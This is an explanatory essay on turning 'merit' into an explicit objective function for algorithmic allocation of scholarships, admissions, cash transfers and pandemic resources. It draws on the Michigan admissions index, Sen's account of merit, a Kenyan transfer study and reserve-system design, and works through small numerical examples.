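# Defining merit as an objective function before a machine allocates by it

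## What merit means and what a machine has to be told

To allocate by merit is to give a scarce good, such as a job, research grant, university place or donor organ, to some candidates before others because of something about them that counts as a reason. Committees and officials have usually made such choices by judgment. When a computer program makes them, or ranks the candidates for the people who do, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as merit and how much of one kind makes up for a lack of another. That is partly a question for moral philosophy and partly one for decision theory, the study of how to choose among options given one's goals.

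The University of Michigan produced an unusually plain example in 1998, when it began to sort applicants to its undergraduate College of Literature, Science, and the Arts by a score out of 150. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gratz et al. v. Bollinger et al* (2003) describes the scoring. Academic performance could earn up to 110 points and everything else up to 40. A Michigan resident got 10 points, the child of a graduate 4, an outstanding essay up to 3, and personal achievement, leadership or public service up to 5. An applicant who belonged to an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority, attended a predominantly minority or disadvantaged high school, or was recruited for athletics got 20 points. A score of 100 or more generally led to admission and 74 or less to delay or rejection, with several bands of postponement in between.

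Anyone can read the university's trade-offs off that sheet. Having a parent who went to Michigan earned more points than an outstanding essay, and living in the state earned twice the maximum for leadership. In her concurring opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor observed that the most outstanding high-school leader in the country could get only a quarter of the points that a minority applicant received automatically. The Court struck down the 20 points for race because they went to every minority applicant without individual consideration. On the same day it upheld the scheme of Michigan's law school, whose staff weighed race along with everything else in each file. By the university's own account, the index had changed only the mechanics of how it used race, not the substance. But a fixed award of 20 points is easier to dispute than the earlier grid of grades and test scores.

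### The terms

Michigan's index had most of the parts that any such rule needs.

| Term | Meaning | In Michigan's index |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Whatever an allocation rule treats as a reason to give a scarce good to one candidate before another; it may include need or expected benefit as well as achievement | Everything that earned points |
| Criterion | One of the considerations that make up merit | Academic performance, leadership |
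| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for a criterion nobody can observe directly | Test scores, in place of readiness for university work |
| Value function | A rule that turns a raw measurement on one criterion into a score showing how much each level is worth | The conversion of a grade average into points |
| Weight | The number that fixes how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another, given the scales in use | Implicit in the points available: 5 for leadership, 10 for residence |
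| Aggregation rule | The formula or procedure that combines scores on several criteria into one score or ranking | Addition |
| Composite score | The single number that an aggregation rule gives a candidate | The total out of 150 |

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that a machine can choose the highest-scoring one. In admissions, the outcome is a whole entering class. If the value of a class is the sum of its members' scores, then admitting from the top of the list until the places run out gives the best class, and one score per applicant is enough. If a student's value depends on who else is coming (a tenth oboist adds less to the orchestra than the first), fixed individual scores are not enough. On this point, O'Connor cited Justice Lewis Powell's earlier view that the weight of a quality may vary from year to year with the mix of students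 and applicants. An index with predetermined points cannot adjust to that mix.

An objective function is misspecified when it differs from what its designers wanted to allocate for. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, describes a case in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. When the pandemic stopped school examinations in Britain, an algorithm produced the grades, starting from teachers' assessments and rankings of their pupils. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation, though it had not said so publicly. The algorithm put most weight on matching each school's earlier results, which penalised the best pupils at schools with poor records. The method was not applied to small classes because they had too few pupils, and this benefited affluent private schools. Nobody had intended to widen educational inequality. Coyle argues that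 keeping each school's grades steady conflicted with treating each pupil fairly, and that the formula served only the first aim. After a few days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

### Sen's argument that merit depends on the objective

The economist Amartya Sen has an argument for using the word "merit" broadly enough to cover even residence in Michigan. *Mérite et justice* (Sen, 2007), the French translation of his essay "Merit and Justice", first published in English around the turn of the century, starts from the idea that rewarding merit means rewarding good or right conduct. What counts as good conduct depends on what one takes a good society to be, so merit is a derivative notion. Until someone states the objectives, neither the word nor the claim that a meritocracy is just has any definite content. Sen likens this lack of definite content to a *justitium*,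 a Latin word for a halt in the administration of justice, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had brought up in a letter to him.

A worked-out theory of justice can supply the missing objectives. Sen's example is John Rawls's justice as fairness, which gives liberty priority and settles on a particular balance between efficiency and equity. But most people whom Rawls influenced, including Sen, accept his general concerns more readily than the exact balance, and Sen sees little hope of reasoned unanimity on where to draw the lines. This is a difficulty for anyone who has to write an objective function, because the function must specify the exact balance.

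Sen distinguishes two grounds for rewarding an action. The first is that the action has good results and a reward will encourage more like it. The second is propriety, meaning that the action was right in itself, whatever its results. A scholarship for past achievement could rest on either ground, to encourage future students or to recognize work well done. Sen concentrates on results, which he takes to be virtually the only ground that economists now defend. If rewards exist for their effects, he argues, then the right reward is whatever produces the effect, whether or not the recipient deserves it. People find this hard to accept. Sen's deliberately unpleasant example is a blackmailer, for whom the appropriate payment is the sum that gets the compromising documents back.

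Sen argues that defenders of meritocracy tend to begin with results and then add things that an argument from results does not support. They move from the merit of an action to the merit of a person, or even a whole group, as though merit were a fixed quality. They treat the reward as owed for its own sake. They also leave the distribution of benefits out of the objective function without giving a reason. The qualities that people treat as merit in itself often reflect the priorities of an earlier time, and people defend them against anyone who asks what they are for now.

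Michael Young, the British sociologist whose satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) made the word famous, thought it good sense to appoint individuals to jobs on their merit, but the opposite when people with merit of one particular kind harden into a closed class (*Down with meritocracy*, 2001). The etymological note *meritocracy* (2019) documents that Alan Fox had used the word, also as an insult, in a socialist journal in May 1956, although Young claimed to have coined it.

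Sen uses India to show how a definition of merit can include a distributive aim. Soon after independence, the new constitution reserved a share of civil service posts for candidates from lower castes, although the service recruited by competitive examination. Part of the justification was fairness to candidates held back by their schooling and social position. The main argument, on Sen's account, was that the upper castes monopolised the administration in practice and received a disproportionate share of government jobs and aid, and that only officials from disadvantaged backgrounds could change this. If the state wanted to reduce social inequality, a candidate's background therefore affected how well the service would do its work. Examination marks would fully measure merit only if the state had no distributive aims.

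Some philosophers resist defining merit by outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) defends the view that merit is internal to a person and distinct from the outcomes it produces. In a hypothetical widget factory with racist workers, Daryl is more skilled, faster and more careful than John, but he belongs to the race the other workers dislike, so he would make fewer widgets an hour than John would. On the internal view, Daryl is still the more meritorious applicant, and a utilitarian who prefers John has found a reason to hire the less meritorious one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin changed his position on a similar question. In 1985 he was willing to call black skin "merit" where it would help a doctor do a particular medical job better. By 2000 he held that race could help a university achieve its goals without being a merit, much as height helps on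 a basketball court.

Ordinary speech is probably closer to the internal view, but Sen's usage is more convenient for writing rules. The factory owner has the same problem under either. A program that ranks applicants by skill picks Daryl, one that ranks them by predicted widgets per hour picks John, and the owner has to decide which ranking to use. Merit still depends on context under the internal view. The encyclopedia entry takes from Aristotle the principle that the best flute should go to the best player, regardless of birth, and applying that principle requires someone to specify that the good being allocated is a flute.

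### What changes when a machine applies the rule

A committee can allocate by merit without settling much of what merit means. In Coyle's example of emergency lending to businesses in the pandemic, people can agree on conditions for a loan even if they disagree about whether the money should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. Many public compromises hold because nobody insists on resolving such disagreements. But Coyle argues in the Brookings essay that to automate the decision, the government has to specify an objective, such as saving jobs, maximising repayments, or perhaps weighting the two equally.

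That is a little too strong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, separates several practices that all go by the name of automation:

- Programmers translate a rule that people have already written into software. The agreed loan conditions could go into code just as they stand, with the quarrel about aims still unresolved.
- A model learns to reproduce past human decisions, such as teachers' grades for essays. Nobody states any weights, and the developers need not recover the ones that the teachers used.
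- Decision makers choose a target, such as an applicant's future grade average at college, and let the data determine which criteria predict it and how strongly. Here someone does have to name the objective, and every other aim of the institution has to fit inside that target or drop out.

In all of them the trade-offs become fixed. A committee can favour need in one case and achievement in the next, perhaps with good reason both times, but a program applies one rule to every file, even if it learned the rule from old decisions and nobody has written it down. Trade-offs can also be fixed without a computer. Michigan's counsellors filled in a worksheet for each applicant, and O'Connor, in the U.S. Supreme Court case, still called the system "a nonindividualized, mechanical one".

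When the rule is fixed, two identical applicants get the same answer no matter who opens the file or when they apply, and people can plan their lives around criteria that don't change. But nobody can take account of a fact that the designers didn't foresee. One state's system for deciding who should have a paid caregiver included a field for foot problems. Because one person was an amputee, an assessor entered that they had none. A human reader would have seen at once what the field was for.

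People disagree about whether trade-offs should be made explicit. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, point out that the need for explicit objectives may expose choices that policy had obscured. There is some evidence that obscuring them does harm. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of the rules American housing authorities use to allocate assistance. They found that the authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although relief for those households looks closer to the basic purpose of the policy. The officials may have intended this, but they rarely gave their reasons while they deliberated, and it is hard to work the reasons out afterwards. Coyle grants that openness might be healthy for democracies in the long run, but doubts that it will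 resolve conflicts where people already distrust the institution. Her doubt is a good reason to think twice about delegating, but a weaker reason to delegate without examining the trade-offs, since the program will apply some set of them anyway.

### Four applicants for two scholarships

Suppose a foundation has two scholarships to give and four applicants. It has scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on achievement so far, expected gain from the award, and need. A higher score always counts in the applicant's favour.

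| Applicant | Achievement | Expected gain | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| C | 100 | 25 | 85 |
| D | 40 | 70 | 90 |

A has a good record and would benefit greatly from the award, but hardly needs the money. B is middling on all three counts. C has the best record and is short of money, but the award would make little difference to what C goes on to do. D has a weak record and the greatest need of the four.

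Before the foundation argues about weights, it can check whether the scores alone are enough to rank any of the candidates. One candidate Pareto-dominates another (the term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if the first scores at least as high on every criterion and strictly higher on at least one. If a fifth applicant had scored 60 on everything, B would have dominated that applicant, and any rule that rewards a higher score on each criterion would put B ahead. The fifth applicant could still have won the second scholarship, because dominance only determines which of the two ranks higher.

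Among the actual four there is no such case.

| Pair | Higher for the first | Higher for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Achievement, expected gain | Need |
| A and C | Expected gain | Achievement, need |
| A and D | Achievement, expected gain | Need |
| B and C | Expected gain | Achievement, need |
| B and D | Achievement | Expected gain, need |
| C and D | Achievement | Expected gain, need |

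Comparing pairs of applicants does not settle the choice either. If the foundation adds up each pair's scores on each criterion, every one of the six possible pairs beats every other on at least one total and loses to it on at least one. A and C, for instance, total 195 for achievement and 95 for need, while C and D total 140 and 175. The scores alone therefore cannot determine the winners. The foundation also has to decide, for example, how many points of achievement it would give up for a point of need, or whether it would trade one for the other at all.

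## Deciding what the allocation is for

The foundation's three scores stand for three reasons to give someone a scholarship. People also use "merit" for a fourth reason, that a candidate will go on to do well. People can easily confuse this with expected gain because both concern the future, but the two often favour different candidates.

### Four purposes as formulas

Suppose the allocator has chosen one outcome to care about, such as an exam mark, income or years of life. For each candidate, let w₀ be the expected outcome without the good and w₁ the expected outcome with it. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, states three of the purposes in much this way, with w standing for welfare. Rewarding achievement needs another quantity, a, for the candidate's record so far.

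| Purpose | Give the good to the candidate with |
|---|---|
| Reward past achievement | the highest a |
| Help the worst off | the lowest w₀ |
| Pick those who will do best afterwards | the highest w₁ |
| Pick those whom the good will improve most | the highest w₁ − w₀ |

No combination of w₀ and w₁ can express the first purpose, because who gets the good now does not change what people have already done. Sen noted that a prize may encourage others, but that effect is mostly on what future candidates do when they hear of it, so the recipient's w₀ and w₁ do not capture it.

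A school has one free place on a summer mathematics course, and four pupils want it. The outcome is each pupil's exam mark next year.

| Pupil | Last year's mark (a) | Without the course (w₀) | With the course (w₁) | Gain (w₁ − w₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 92 | 74 | 78 | 4 |
| L | 85 | 88 | 91 | 3 |
| M | 60 | 58 | 76 | 18 |
| N | 35 | 30 | 36 | 6 |

K had the best mark last year but has since missed a term through illness. A school that rewards achievement picks K, one that helps the worst off picks N, one that wants the student who will finish best picks L, and one that wants the largest improvement picks M.

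If the school wants the highest total mark across its pupils, it should also pick M. The four marks total 250 without the course, and the course adds only the chosen pupil's gain, so the total would be 268 with M and 253 with L. But the course would look better with L if people judged it by its pupil's exam result, just as a selective institution can have excellent graduates without having done much for them.

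The foundation has two awards to make and would choose a different pair for each of the four purposes. It would choose C and A for achievement, D and C for need, and A and D for expected gain. To find who would do best afterwards, it could treat 100 minus need as the outcome without the award and add the gain, assuming that the two scales use the same units. The totals are 180 for A, 100 for B, 80 for D and 40 for C, so A and B would win. B does not lead on any measure and wins only under this rule. B's place does not depend much on the assumption about units, since D would overtake B only if a point of gain were worth more than about 4.3 points of need.

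### What institutions actually do

The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the principles by which particular institutions share out particular goods and burdens. Utilitarianism and Rawls's theory are meant to cover a whole society, whereas a principle of local justice may suit allocating kidneys but not school places. As Das notes in his account of Elster, a series of locally just decisions can still add up to a serious problem for one group.

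Das finds all three of his formulas in use. Homelessness services in most of the United States prioritize the most vulnerable, sometimes by a score and sometimes at a case officer's discretion. Some elite public schools take pupils who are already exceptionally gifted and would finish highest, even if the school adds little. Battlefield medics and hospitals short of ventilators tend to treat people in the middle range, because w₁ − w₀ is small both for patients who will recover without help and for those who cannot be saved.

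Institutions also use principles that have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, such as lotteries, queues, quotas and, at Michigan, a preference for the children of graduates. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee that decided who would get dialysis relied heavily on social worth, giving much weight to economic status. Das presents this case as a warning to anyone who plans to learn an objective from the judgments of committees or the public.

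An institution can have good reason to choose a principle that produces worse results overall. Transplant programmes commonly put sicker patients first, though total outcomes might be better if surgeons operated on people earlier in their illness. Das's explanation is that people would otherwise feel that society might abandon them, which is itself harmful. He also reports work with Nguyen and Garnett on what economists call the price of fairness, the total benefit lost by following a fairness rule. They found that treating the most vulnerable first often lost more benefit than giving priority to those who would gain most, which may help explain why people accept triage in a short emergency.

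Researchers who build allocation algorithms also choose different aims in different fields. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, reviewed 75 papers from 2020 to 2023. The most common goal was vulnerability in healthcare and disaster relief, and the outcome after allocation in organ transplantation. Only 9 percent of the papers, about seven, covered transplantation, so this is weak evidence about that field. Still, the finding contrasts with the sickest-first practice that Das describes, and a transplant programme that adopted one of these algorithms could change its purpose without deciding to. Only about a third of the 75 papers discussed the ethics of their goal.

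### When the poorest are not the ones who gain most

Antipoverty programmes usually look for the most deprived households. If those households also gain the most from help, nobody has to choose between the second and fourth purposes, because both lead to the same people. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this held for a cash programme in Kenya. An earlier working paper with the same title (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in detail.

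The charity GiveDirectly worked in 653 villages in Siaya County, in western Kenya. Households qualified if they lived under a thatched roof, as 35 to 40 percent did. The researchers randomly assigned villages to receive the programme or not. In the villages that received it, each qualifying household got 87,000 shillings, about $1,000 at the exchange rate, in three payments over eight months. The total equalled 75 percent of an average household's yearly spending. Interviewers returned between 9 and 31 months after the scheduled start, and the analysis covers 4,749 qualifying households.

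Nobody can observe both w₀ and w₁ for one household, since it either gets the money or doesn't. The researchers therefore predicted them from 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size, livestock and whether there was an elderly member. They used generalized random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts households into similar groups. They used one forest to predict how a household would fare without the money, and another to find groups in which the difference between treated and untreated households was unusually large or small. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, they divided the data into five parts and predicted each part using only the other four, repeating this 150 times with different divisions.

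They then classed households as most deprived if their predicted outcomes without the transfer were in the bottom half, and as most impacted if their predicted effects were in the top half. In the working paper, consumption per person without the transfer was 45 percent lower in the deprived half than in the impacted half. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64 percent more in the impacted half. Only 26 percent of the most deprived half also belonged to the most impacted half, compared with about 50 percent if the two groupings had been unrelated. For income, the overlap was 45 percent.

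The evidence that households differ in how much they gain is much stronger for consumption than for anything else. For assets and income, Haushofer and colleagues could not rule out that every household gained the same amount (p = 0.53 and 0.38). Even for consumption, their preferred confidence interval for the difference in effects between the two halves just includes zero.

Household size was the strongest predictor of both deprivation and impact. Even without the transfer, larger households were less deprived, and they gained more from it, though every household received the same sum. The result also depended on how the researchers measured food security. An index built from questions such as how often people had skipped meals showed equal gains in the deprived and impacted halves, while total household food consumption rose about twice as much in the impacted half. The index behaves like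 a per-person measure, so the effect of a fixed sum is harder to see in it when the household is large. A programme aiming to "improve food security most" would therefore choose different households depending on which measure it used.

### How redistributive a planner has to be

A planner need not choose between the two halves. The Kenyan study ranks households by the rise in social welfare that a transfer would bring, which in its simplest form is

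W(w₁) − W(w₀)

where W converts an outcome into its value to society. If W is a straight line, an extra dollar counts the same for everyone and the rule picks those who gain most. If W flattens as outcomes rise, a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone poorer. The researchers mainly used W(w) = (1 − e^(−αw))/α, in which a larger α means a stronger preference for the poor. At α = 0 the formula becomes the straight line. As α grows very large, the ranking comes to depend on w₀ alone, provided that everyone gains something.

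The school can use the same formula to allocate its one place. When α is zero, the place goes to M, who would gain three times as much as N. Once α reaches about 0.033, the place goes to N instead. At that value, an extra mark for a pupil expecting 30 counts two and a half times as much as an extra mark for a pupil expecting 58.

Few officials could say what their α is. Haushofer and colleagues make it easier to picture with a gamble that has equal chances of paying $100 or nothing. Someone with α = 0 would want at least $50 to give it up. People in a Nairobi laboratory had an average α of about 0.001, which corresponds to a minimum price of roughly $49. In the working paper, a planner who had to fund one half or the other would prefer the most impacted half until their minimum price fell to between $36 and $38. Another option is to infer a planner's values from past choices, which researchers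 have tried with Mexico's PROGRESA transfers.

The strongest preference the researchers considered, α = 0.015, lowers the price to $33. In the working paper, a planner with that preference who could fund any half of the households would still send 64 percent of the transfers to households outside the most deprived half when judging by consumption, and 41 percent when judging by income. The income figure fell to 19 percent in the published version, so the working paper's shares probably understate how far a strongly redistributive planner would favour the deprived.

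The researchers' conclusion also became more guarded. In 2022 they wrote that targeting deprivation alone was generally unattractive, even for a highly redistributive planner. The published study, by Haushofer and colleagues, makes an exception for planners whose preferences are "extremely redistributive". In both versions poverty still counts, because any planner with α above zero gives some weight to w₀, but the researchers found that w₀ should rarely get all the weight.

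Applying the Kenyan pattern elsewhere without checking it would be a mistake. The working paper cites a study of a cash programme in Niger, by Premand and Schnitzer, that found no evidence of such a trade-off. *Can digital cash transfers serve those in active conflict* (Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2025) found that transfers in Sudan appeared less effective for poorer households, as in Kenya, but also for larger households, the opposite of the Kenyan result. A foundation that copied the Kenyan rule in Sudan could favour the households that gained least.

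### Predicted risk and predicted effect

Estimating the effect of help usually requires an experiment, while predicting who will do badly requires only old records. Many organisations therefore predict the risk of a bad outcome and direct help to the people at highest risk, hoping that these people will also benefit most. In the notation above, they rank people by w₀ instead of w₁ − w₀.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, checked this hope against two experiments at community colleges of the City University of New York. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 the researchers' partners sent extra texts and emails to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed. In 2018 they sent them to about 86 percent of 40,638 students. The messages reminded students of the June deadline, told them where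 to get help and warned that they could lose money. Filing by the deadline rose from 37 to 43 percent in the first year and from 38 to 50 percent in the second.

Everyone in the treatment groups got the reminders, so Athey and colleagues used the results to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only some students. Choosing the students least likely to file did very poorly, while choosing the most likely did fairly well. The best approach was to start with students in the middle and leave the least likely until last. With that approach, reminding half the students in 2017 would have achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding them all, compared with about 50 percent for a random half.

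The study's preferred model assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor, which may explain why students in the middle benefit most. If the factor were 1.5, a student with a 10 percent chance of filing would rise to 14 percent and one with a 90 percent chance to 93 percent, but a student at 50 percent would rise to 60. A text message can persuade a wavering student to file but does little for one who has left college, and the researchers found smaller effects among students who were no longer enrolled.

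This doesn't show that helping the students least likely to file is a bad use of money in general. The help was only a reminder to file by a non-binding deadline, and an hour with an adviser might have produced a different ranking. The New York result is not isolated, since marketing research that Athey and colleagues cite has found a similar gap between risk and effect in programmes to stop customers from leaving. But it doesn't show which students need aid most, and a college that exists to help the worst off might still choose to spend more on reaching them.

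### What estimates of effect cannot settle

The fourth purpose has received the most attention here because it is the hardest to carry out. Even in a large experiment, an estimate for one person is much less reliable than the average. In New York, the estimated effects for individual students were so noisy that a simple model based on each student's predicted chance of filing chose better than a flexible one that estimated effects directly. The choice of method can also create false confidence. A rule that picks the highest predictions will also pick many of the largest errors. When the Kenyan researchers used ordinary regression instead of the forest, it selected a group of households with a predicted consumption gain of 816, but the group's actual gain was 354.

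Without an experiment the task is harder still. Records of past allocations show how recipients did with the good and how others did without it, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Past lotteries can help. Das mentions research on matching refugee families to cities that relied on earlier random placements. If an institution has never given the good to a certain kind of person, its records contain little about how such people would do with it. A poor proxy can also distort w₀ before any estimation begins, as happens when health costs are used to measure need.

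Better data would not remove the moral difficulty. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults seem to have gained less from the money. If discrimination or lack of opportunity keeps people from benefiting, a rule that follows w₁ − w₀ gives the good to those who were already favoured. Haushofer and colleagues raise this objection and suggest that such households may need longer or different help. An estimate of effect also has no bearing on desert. K may have earned the summer place by years of work, and a gain of 4 marks is no evidence against that. If the school thinks such work deserves recognition, it has to include the variable a in the objective and say why.

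Before anyone chooses measures or weights, the designer should be able to write one sentence that names the purpose, any second purpose, the outcome and the date for judging it. The foundation might write, "We award these two scholarships so that more students finish a degree, we value the same gain more highly when it goes to a student in greater need, we give some credit for work already done, and we will judge the awards by who has graduated five years from now."

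## Deciding whether the criteria must form one ranking

The foundation's sentence states what the scholarships are for, but it doesn't determine which two applicants win. An obvious next step is to combine achievement, expected gain and need into one score, rank the applicants by it and fund the top two. Using a machine doesn't require this, despite a familiar argument that it does. A program whose choices are consistent behaves as if it were maximising a single number, but that number can be assigned to a group of winners instead of to each person, and it need not be a weighted sum.

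### From consistent choices to a single number

Unlike a committee, which can adjourn when it cannot decide between two files, a program has to return an answer for every set of files it might receive. So for any two options x and y, its designers must settle whether x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as x, or both (a tie). Decision theorists call comparisons complete if they cover every pair, and transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z.

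If there are finitely many options and the comparisons between them are complete and transitive, each option can be scored by counting. Each option gets one point for every option it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity means that x gets every point that y gets. If x is strictly better, x also gets a point for being at least as good as itself, which y does not get because y is not at least as good as x. Better options therefore have more points, tied options have equal points, and a machine that picks the highest total picks a best option.

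This proves less than people sometimes think. The points show only the order of the options, not how much better one is than another, so squaring them all would change no choice. A program that must always choose between two applicants can also still be intransitive. If it prefers whichever applicant is better on most criteria, it can prefer one applicant to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Choices can also be complete and transitive without reflecting merit, as when a program chooses by alphabetical order.

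### How inconsistent trade-offs waste awards

The better reason to want consistency is that inconsistent choices can achieve less than was possible, even by the designer's own criteria. Suppose the foundation has a northern and a southern panel. Each has one extra award to give and two applicants, whom it judges only on expected gain and need.

| Panel | Applicant | Expected gain | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
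| North | P | 60 | 40 |
| North | Q | 40 | 50 |
| South | R | 60 | 40 |
| South | S | 50 | 70 |

The northern panel picks Q, giving up 20 points of gain for 10 points of need. The southern panel picks R, refusing to give up 10 points of gain for 30 points of need. Each choice is defensible alone, but together the winners total 100 for gain and 90 for need, while P and S would have totalled 110 for each. The foundation does worse on both criteria because its panels gave need different weights relative to gain.

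The panels would have avoided this by giving need the same weight relative to gain, whatever that weight was. If both had treated a point of need as worth one point of gain, they would have picked P and S. If they had treated it as worth three points, they would have picked Q and S, and if a tenth of a point, P and R. No other choice of one winner per panel beats any of these pairs on both total need and total gain. The argument therefore supports using a single weight but doesn't show which one to use.

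It also assumes that the totals are what the foundation cares about. Swapping the winners may not be an improvement if living costs differ so much that 40 points of need mean different things in the north and the south, or if a donor gave the southern award specifically for promise. But a foundation that relies on such a reason should be able to state it, and a difference in the panels' judgment doesn't qualify.

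### Ranking people and choosing groups

The foundation could rank applicants by a single number other than a weighted sum. For example, it could rank its original four applicants by their worst score, which would put B first with 64, ahead of D with 40, C with 25 and A with 10. That ranking is complete and transitive, yet no weighted sum with positive weights puts B first. A mixture of 31 percent A, 20 percent C and 49 percent D averages about 69 for achievement, 67 for expected gain and 64.2 for need, all above B's 64. The mixture therefore outscores B under any positive weights, so at least one of A, C and D must as well.

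Choosing consistently doesn't require ranking people either. For example, the foundation could give one scholarship to the highest achiever and the other to the neediest of the rest.

- If A, B and C apply, C has the best record and B is needier than A, so C and B win.
- If A, B and D apply, A has the best record and D is needier than B, so A and D win.

B wins and A loses when C is in the pool, so a single list would have to rank B above A. But the list would also have to rank A above B, because A wins and B loses when D is in the pool. No formula can produce a list of people that does both.

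An objective over pairs avoids this problem. It can score each pair as 101 times the higher achievement score plus the other member's need. The factor of 101 makes one point of achievement outweigh any possible difference in need.

| Pair | Higher achievement | Other member's need | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95 | 64 | 9,659 |
| A and C | 100 | 10 | 10,110 |
| A and D | 95 | 90 | 9,685 |
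| B and C | 100 | 64 | 10,164 |
| B and D | 64 | 90 | 6,554 |
| C and D | 100 | 90 | 10,190 |

B and C have the highest value of the three pairs without D, and A and D have the highest value of the three pairs without C. With all four in the pool, the scholarships go to C and D. A machine can maximise the value of a pair as easily as any other number, and the choices are consistent as choices of pairs.

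The drawback is that rejections are harder to explain. B could complain of beating A one year and losing to A the next, though neither file had changed. The foundation would have a good answer, but it would be more complicated than "your score was lower".

### Reserve systems

The foundation's rule is a small reserve system, which divides the units into categories and ranks candidates differently for each. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) proposed reserves for rationing in the Covid-19 pandemic. Most American plans at the time ranked all patients in one order and used it for every unit. For ventilators, the order was often based on points. In 2009, Douglas White and colleagues created the leading points table that combined several principles.

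| Principle | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives (organ-failure score) | Below 6 | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 | Above 12 |
| Save the most years (other illnesses) | None | Minor | Major | Severe, death likely within a year |
| Give everyone a chance to live through life's stages (age) | 12 to 40 | 41 to 60 | 61 to 74 | Over 74 |

Staff add up the points, and the patient with the lowest total goes first. Suppose one patient is a 30-year-old whom another illness will probably kill within a year, and the other is an 80-year-old with no other illness. If both have organ-failure scores below 6, they tie at 6 points each. The tie may be right, but none of the three principles implies it. It results from dividing each scale into four steps and counting every step equally.

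Pathak and colleagues object that these values have no natural scale and that some are incommensurable, meaning they share no common standard of measurement. They add that a score for each person cannot express a concern about the make-up of the whole group, such as whether disadvantaged communities get at least their share. Sometimes planners left out a value because they were using a single order. Many ethicists wanted priority for essential health workers, who take risks for others and can save lives if they recover. Planners in Minnesota and New York dropped the idea because health workers might get every ventilator if all were allocated by one order. In April 2020 Massachusetts set out its points precisely but promised these workers "heightened priority" without explaining how to apply it.

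In a reserve system, the designers choose the categories, the number of units in each and the order of candidates within each. Health workers can then come first for some ventilators and compete equally for the rest. *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) describes how the idea spread once vaccines arrived. In October 2020 a committee of the U.S. National Academies recommended reserving 10 percent of doses for the most disadvantaged quarter of areas, and more than a dozen states and local jurisdictions adopted some kind of reserve. Massachusetts set aside 20 percent for hard-hit areas. California gave 40 percent to the most vulnerable quarter of its communities and 20 percent to each of the other quarters. Richmond, Virginia, divided its doses among older people, essential workers, people with medical conditions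 and a small remainder, and used different criteria within each group.

That is decent evidence that officials can agree on reserves when they cannot agree on a formula, but it does not show that the doses reached the people the officials had in mind.

### The trade-offs inside a reserve

Defenders of a single function have a strong reply, which is that a reserve also sets trade-offs, but less visibly. The order in which an institution fills the categories can by itself change who wins. If A, B and C apply and the foundation awards the achievement scholarship first, C wins it and B wins the need scholarship. If the foundation awards the need scholarship first, C wins it as the neediest applicant and A wins the achievement scholarship. The foundation could advertise the same two scholarships in either case.

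In a larger example from the 2022 paper by Pathak and colleagues, 80 essential staff and 120 other patients need intensive care at a hospital with 100 intensive-care beds. Doctors score patients by the harm a bed would prevent, and the scores are spread evenly over the same range in both groups. Without any priority for staff, 40 staff and 60 others get beds. The hospital then reserves 20 beds for staff.

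- If it fills the 80 open beds first, staff win 32 of them on their scores and then take the 20 reserved beds, 52 in all.
- If it fills the reserved beds first, the 20 highest-scoring staff take those and leave the competition. The remaining staff win only 20 open beds, so the total is 40, exactly as if there were no reserve.

Something similar can happen unnoticed for years. Boston reserved half the seats at its schools for neighbourhood children, and Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, describes the unintended "de facto elimination" of that priority between 2005 and 2013. The direction of the effect can also be hard to predict. The 2020 paper considers a common type of reserve system in which nobody benefits from more than one special category. It proves that, with at most five categories, filling a category earlier never helps its beneficiaries, and it constructs a case with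 six categories in which filling one earlier does help them.

In the hospital example, suppose the scores run from 0 to 1. When the hospital fills the open beds first, it admits 52 of the 80 staff, which means everyone above 0.35, and 48 of the 120 others, everyone above 0.60. A single list that added 0.25 to every staff member's score would admit exactly the same people. So the committee has chosen a trade-off, a bonus of 0.25 for essential staff, whether or not any member considered that number.

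But the reserve and the bonus stop being equivalent when the pool changes. If 40 staff and 160 others had needed beds, the same reserve would have admitted staff above 0.10 and others above 0.60, doubling the implied bonus to 0.50. A reserve guarantees a number of beds, so the implied bonus varies with the pool. A points system fixes the bonus instead, and the number of staff admitted varies. New York's planners feared that nobody else would get a ventilator, so a reserve would have suited them. A hospital that wants to limit the harm it accepts to favour staff would do better with points.

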